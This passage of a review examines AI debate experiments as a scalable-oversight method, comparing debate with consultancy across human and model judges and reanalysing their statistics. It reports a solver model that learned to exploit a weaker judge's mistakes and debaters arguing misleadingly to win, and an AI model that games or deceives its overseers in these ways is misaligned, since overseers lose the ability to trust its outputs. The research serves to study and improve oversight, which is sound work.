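The researchers also ran a tournament between debaters of different strengths, with language models as judges, and rated the debaters with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Models won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so verdicts became more accurate. In consultancies, however, more persuasive advisers led to less accurate verdicts. The models already argued well for correct answers, so selecting their most persuasive arguments mostly improved their case for wrong ones.

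That result is some of the best support for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the quotation tool. Without the tool, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story and the judge could not have found out. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, so the models may have been worse at lying than one trained only to win. When human judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly or chosen poor quotations.

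### Judges who can see everything

When a text is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by showing the relevant part. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether debate would still help if the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Models filled every role, with Gemini 1.5 Pro debating and either it or one of three weaker models judging. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science questions as well as questions about hidden texts.

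Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, the results were less impressive:

- **Hidden text:** debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves.
- **Nothing hidden:** one of the two middling judges gained slightly (p = 0.037), and the other showed no significant gain (p = 0.1). The weakest judge did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself.
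- **Questions with images:** debate and direct answering were about equal.

Using three rounds instead of one made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign, although they thought models trained to debate might make better use of the extra rounds. They called their results weakly promising overall and suggested that judges trained to judge debates might have done better.

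Both 2024 studies used models that are now outdated, but the main contrast they found still holds. Debate is most useful when debaters can show the judge something the judge hasn't seen.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues also pointed out that consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI system usually gives its best guess. They therefore tried "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. On the questions about hidden texts, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could score 88% by always agreeing with it.

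Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancies were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their verdicts were little help in catching errors. In "open debate", one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges in this format rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Which format is better depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are.

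Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants questions that required specialist knowledge and let them chat freely with GPT-4. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

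Debate's lead over consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat trusting a model that is usually right. Consultancy is a reasonable comparison if the concern is a model that deceives its users, but it exaggerates debate's benefit if the model only makes occasional mistakes.

### Debate as a training signal

All of these experiments used debate to answer questions, not to train models. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate a training signal debate could provide. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and neither debating model had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

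Debate improved the judgments for three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting incorrect solutions. Debate had no effect for the other two combinations, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but these two results suggest why adding a critic might not help.

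A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit. Further rebuttals added no measurable benefit, which fits the earlier finding that extra rounds made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, did use debate in training. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another criticized the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged. When the solver trained without a critic, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and got worse at mathematics. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate for much longer, and the solver got more problems right. But the researchers had to restrict what the solver and critic could do, because otherwise the critic could learn to fool the judge too.

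In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers if persuaded, rather than defend opposing answers. On very hard questions with no hidden information, model judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after standard debates. The comparison assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, but debate is meant mainly for cases where one of them might not be.

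### People with beliefs of their own

Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinion about the stories before a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who each judged several claims before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

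Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for the other group. The two methods differed mainly among people with mainstream views, who became less accurate with a single adviser. Advisers who argued for a false claim were especially harmful when the judge had started out right. Only 49.3% of those judgments were still correct afterwards. Hearing an opposing debater seems to have helped people keep their correct answers.

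In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. About half the participants in each experiment began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged one pair of statements before and after reading a debate or questioning an adviser.

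| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

(The p-values include a correction for the number of tests.)

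The paper's main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the group in the second row, not from all 507 people. The percentages fit a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. Because they began below 50%, guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score by nearly nine points on average. Their final score isn't reliably better than guessing.

The other groups make the result more believable, since accuracy rose in all three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate. Their combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, using group sizes inferred from the percentages. This improvement is probably real but modest. Discussing the question with others afterwards made little further difference.

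The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is much weaker. To test it, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had taught them that supersonic airliners existed, they should get the second question right.

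After the debate, 58.4% did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and the corrected p-value is 1.0. This isn't evidence that anything carried over, though it doesn't prove that nothing did, because correcting for many tests can raise the p-value of even a suggestive result to 1.0.

Carro and colleagues point out that people scored almost the same on the related question as on the one debated, with a difference of 0.8 points. But the interval around that difference extends about 14 points in either direction. If nothing had carried over, people would have scored about 50% on the related question, a gap of roughly eight points. That gap is well within the interval, so the experiment was too small to distinguish complete transfer from none.

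When model judges in the same study had no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. These models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had less to gain than people did. The contrast in the paper's title may therefore reflect what the judges knew as much as how well they judge.

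The human experiments of 2025 and 2026 used short claims and questions, without a long text such as a 5,000-word story for the debaters to search. Khan and colleagues' 88% seems to be the most recent result from human judges of debates about long texts.

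## Why the arguments did not help: the explanations compared

The later experiments changed so many conditions at once that their better results don't show why the arguments did not help in 2022. The table compares the OpenAI and NYU experiments.

| | OpenAI, free text (2019) | OpenAI, structured rules (2019–2020) | NYU, single-turn (2022) | NYU, two-turn (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Physics puzzles | Physics puzzles | Questions about long stories | The same kind of questions |
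| Expertise gap | Judges knew little physics | Judges knew little physics | Judges could only skim the story | Judges could read only part of the story |
| Turns | Alternating statements | Several rounds, each narrower than the last | One argument per answer | One argument and one counter-argument per answer |
| Could judges ask questions? | Yes, after the first attempts | No | No | No |
| Time limit | About an hour spent; later a ten-minute target | Ten minutes; later five for the final round | 90 seconds | Five minutes for each of two judgments |
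| Measure of success | Comparison with baselines, then 90% correct | 90% correct | Accuracy compared with snippets alone | The same, with the option to abstain |
| Result | Unreliable; no accuracy published | Stopped by errors neither debater could find; no accuracy published | 70–71% with arguments, 73–74% without | 78–83% with arguments, 81–83% without, leaving out abstentions |

Even the two NYU experiments, which used the same questions and opening arguments, differed in time limit, judges and pay as well as in the number of turns.

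### Reactions in 2022

Bowman called the single-turn result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He thought it shouldn't change anyone's view of debate unless they cared about this heavily restricted version. He stayed broadly optimistic after the two-turn result. When a reader asked where single-turn debate might work, he said he had no particular reason for optimism. His best suggestion was fairly simple questions, where someone could write out a complete argument and any flaw would be obvious.

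Barnes commented under Bowman's post that OpenAI's short-story debates had failed mostly because people couldn't explain their own readings, but doubted that this was the problem at NYU. Barnes guessed that the NYU debates lacked depth. With one argument on each side, the debaters couldn't narrow a disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check.

Christiano expected debates with several turns to succeed. He liked the questions because single-turn debate failed on them so clearly, which made them a good test for more sophisticated rules. He also thought it quite plausible that some method other than debate would be easier to get working. All three blamed the failure more on the format than on the idea of debate.

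### Turns, time and questions

If the problem was too few turns, accuracy should rise as debates get longer, but extra rounds don't reliably help. Adding counter-arguments in NYU's experiment raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between language models, judged by other models that could not see the story. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, so a single round can be useful in some conditions. With more rounds, the strongest judge's accuracy held steady and weaker judges' accuracy fell. OpenAI's free-text debates also had plenty of turns and still failed to narrow.

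Michael and colleagues suspect that the risk of exposure made arguments in the 2023 debates more honest and informative from the start. The judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied might be caught. NYU's counter-argument writers knew that nobody would answer them, and the one who quoted *The Snare* out of context exploited this.

If debates need to be open-ended, that would explain why a fixed second turn did so little. But Khan and colleagues' debates were also fixed, at three rounds. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so nobody could answer the last round's arguments, and human judges were still right 88% of the time. Open-ended debate may help, but judges can evidently do well without it.

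Lack of time explains the single-turn result fairly well but the two-turn result poorly. The Mechanical Turk judges in the single-turn experiment spent a median of 57 seconds on arguments, snippets and story together, so many of them can't have read the arguments with much care. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds to read the opening material and give a verdict. They had no time limit and no story to search, and some of them were reading only snippets.

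Even the single-turn experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Parrish and colleagues found no significant relationship between judges' average time and their accuracy, though that comparison is weak because slow and fast judges differ in other ways. The two-turn experiment is a better test because its judges could spend up to ten minutes on a question, and the arguments still didn't help them. At OpenAI, judges spent about an hour on a debate without reaching reliable verdicts.

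Michael and colleagues also list the judge's freedom to ask questions as a likely reason why their debates went better, since a confused judge can ask for clarification. But the OpenAI judges who spent an hour could question the debaters too. (Michael and colleagues describe OpenAI's debates as having no judge interaction, which is true of the structured debates but not of these earlier ones.) In the most direct test, by Khan and colleagues, people were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. When Khan and colleagues used models as judges, adding questions from a model lowered accuracy.

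Questions may matter more when there is no opponent. In the same study, debate's lead over consultancy was clearer when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) than when they asked their own questions (p = 0.048). Debate accuracy was the same in both versions, so people may have got more out of a lone adviser by questioning it themselves, whereas in a debate the other debater already does the questioning.

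### Judges who could look at the story

NYU's judges could also read the story itself. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge may learn more from skimming the story than from the debaters, and so give the debaters little attention. If that's right, debate should help much more when judges can't see the text, and the experiments by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues suggest that it does.

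Access to the story may explain why NYU's judges neglected the arguments, but it doesn't explain why the arguments helped so little when judges did read them. Even after skimming the story and seeing the snippets, the single-turn judges scored about 16 percentage points below people who had read the whole story, so the arguments could still have helped a lot.

The snippets could explain that. If they already contained most of what a judge could use, removing the arguments should not lower accuracy, and in both NYU experiments it didn't. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the story hidden. In both debates and consultancies, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues argue that any free prose helps the dishonest side by giving it more room to mislead. They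 still kept the arguments in their main experiments because they considered the format more natural for people to read.

This test is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because only the presence of the prose changed. Its weakness is that the judge was a model. NYU's two-turn pilot came close to the same test with people. Its 32 judges first gave verdicts without seeing the story, some from snippets alone and others from snippets and arguments. Parrish and colleagues published how long those verdicts took but not how often they were right.

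In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, lone advisers quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did between them. By the end, consultancies had revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate after consultancies. The amount of quotation therefore doesn't explain the judges' accuracy. Judges seem to need someone to supply the passages that a liar leaves out. NYU's snippets met that need, because a writer defending the right answer had picked half of the sets. An opponent may therefore help mainly by choosing evidence, which requires no arguing.

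### Debatable questions and distrustful judges

In a comment on Bowman's post, a reader called TLW asked whether good arguments for two different answers just meant that the question was bad. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that judges couldn't reliably tell which one in the time they had. Most of the questions have an answer that readers can find if they have enough time. But finding an answer is easier than showing someone else why it's right, as Barnes's team had discovered with its short story.

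If the arguments failed because some questions call for interpretation, they should have helped on factual questions and had no effect, or done some harm, on the rest. Nobody has published that comparison, but it is still possible because Parrish and colleagues released their judges' answers along with the arguments. If 30% of the 1,472 released questions call for interpretation, each condition has about 440 such questions and 1,300 answers to them, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of about five percentage points.

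Later researchers chose their questions more carefully. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, which may account for some of their success. Michael and colleagues blamed a faulty question for only 13% of their failed debates, and slight differences in meaning for 8%. Mistakes by judges and honest debaters were much more common causes, but the researchers had already filtered out many of the questions most likely to cause problems.

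Judges' distrust can't have hidden a large benefit from the arguments. Of the 91 single-turn judges who answered the survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments. If the arguments had raised everyone else's accuracy by five points, the average would still have risen by nearly four, but NYU measured a fall of two or three.

Distrust does not seem to prevent debate from working. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotations, and those judges did well. Michael and colleagues argue that in a real exchange, a claim becomes more believable when a capable opponent fails to refute it. Single-turn judges saw no such exchange, so their distrust looks more like a result of the format than a separate cause of failure.

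### What the experiments could detect

The single-turn experiment was large, with 4,416 answers per condition on the released questions. At an accuracy of about 71%, the standard error (how much a result would vary by chance) is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 4,416), or 0.7 percentage points, and about 1.0 point for the difference between two conditions.

These figures treat every answer as independent, but the answers are not fully independent. Three people answering the same hard question tend to get it wrong together, and each of the 194 judges answered many questions. If all three people always agreed, which is the most extreme case, the standard error for one condition would rise to 1.2 points. Some of this error cancels out when comparing conditions, because they used the same questions and many of the same judges. A cautious guess for the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, which gives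 a 95% margin of about three points either way.

Judges scored two or three points lower with arguments than with snippets alone. Even with the cautious margin of error, the arguments are very unlikely to have helped by more than about a point. The true effect could be a loss of five points, or zero. This is a solid negative result, but only for judges who were short of time and read arguments that did not respond to each other.

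The two-turn experiment is much less conclusive. If each of its roughly 13 judges answered 50 questions in each condition (the real number is unpublished) with around 80% accuracy, chance alone would make the measured effect of the arguments vary by about eight points from one judge to the next. The average effect across 13 judges would then have a 95% margin of error of nearly five points either way, and more if the arguments helped some judges more than others. The experiment could easily have missed a true benefit of three or four points.

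NYU measured the weakest form of debate precisely and a somewhat better form imprecisely. The two results agree, but the second paper adds less than its title suggests. It makes a ten-point benefit from counter-arguments unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

This kind of calculation isn't possible for OpenAI's experiments because the team published no counts. It had given up on statistical comparisons in 2019, partly because they were slow, and that choice was discussed again in 2025.

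### What should count as success

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes argued for experiments that test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer "with very high reliability". Barnes contrasted this with showing that debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires so many trials that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that a high standard had distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones, and that he had recently been making the same point to Jacob Pfau.

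The arithmetic supports Barnes. Reliably detecting a difference between 71% and 74% takes about 3,500 answers per condition. Showing that judges are right more than 95% of the time takes only 59 debates, if they get every one right. A team that needs 59 debates can spend hours on each. NYU needed thousands of answers for its single-turn experiment, and paid people 15 cents plus a bonus for each answer, which took a minute or two.

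Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how much the two standards can differ. In their main result, debate beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, but it failed badly by Barnes's standard because people were still right only 57.6% of the time. Even the most accurate way of combining several people's verdicts, a vote weighted by confidence, reached only 65.3%.

But a high target also has problems. The answer key has to be at least as reliable as the target, and QuALITY's answer key probably limits even a perfect judge to about 92.5%. To reach OpenAI's 90% on the less strictly filtered questions of 2022, judges would have had to do as well as people who had read the entire story.

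High accuracy after a debate also doesn't show that the arguments helped. If trained judges were right 95% of the time, they might have done as well with the quotations alone. Only a comparison can rule that out, and the NYU experiments of 2022 remain valuable because they included one. Without the snippets-only condition, the single-turn experiment would have looked like a modest success, because judges with snippets and arguments did better than judges with only the story.

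Khan and colleagues use a measure that falls between the two standards. They take the gap in accuracy between a judge with no help and a judge who has read the text, and calculate how much of it a method closes. For their model judges, debate closed about 60%. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 60% with no help to 88% with debate. That closes 97% of the gap if people who had read the stories would get 89% of these questions right, and 70% if they would get all of them right. By the same measure, NYU's snippets and arguments together closed roughly 15%, and the snippets alone closed more than a quarter. The comparison is rough, because NYU's judges began with access to the story and so had less to gain from quotations.

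Reliability also depends on whether the judge has to answer every question. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and human judges were right on 94% of them. NYU's two-turn judges, who could abstain, were never more than 83% accurate on the questions they chose to answer.
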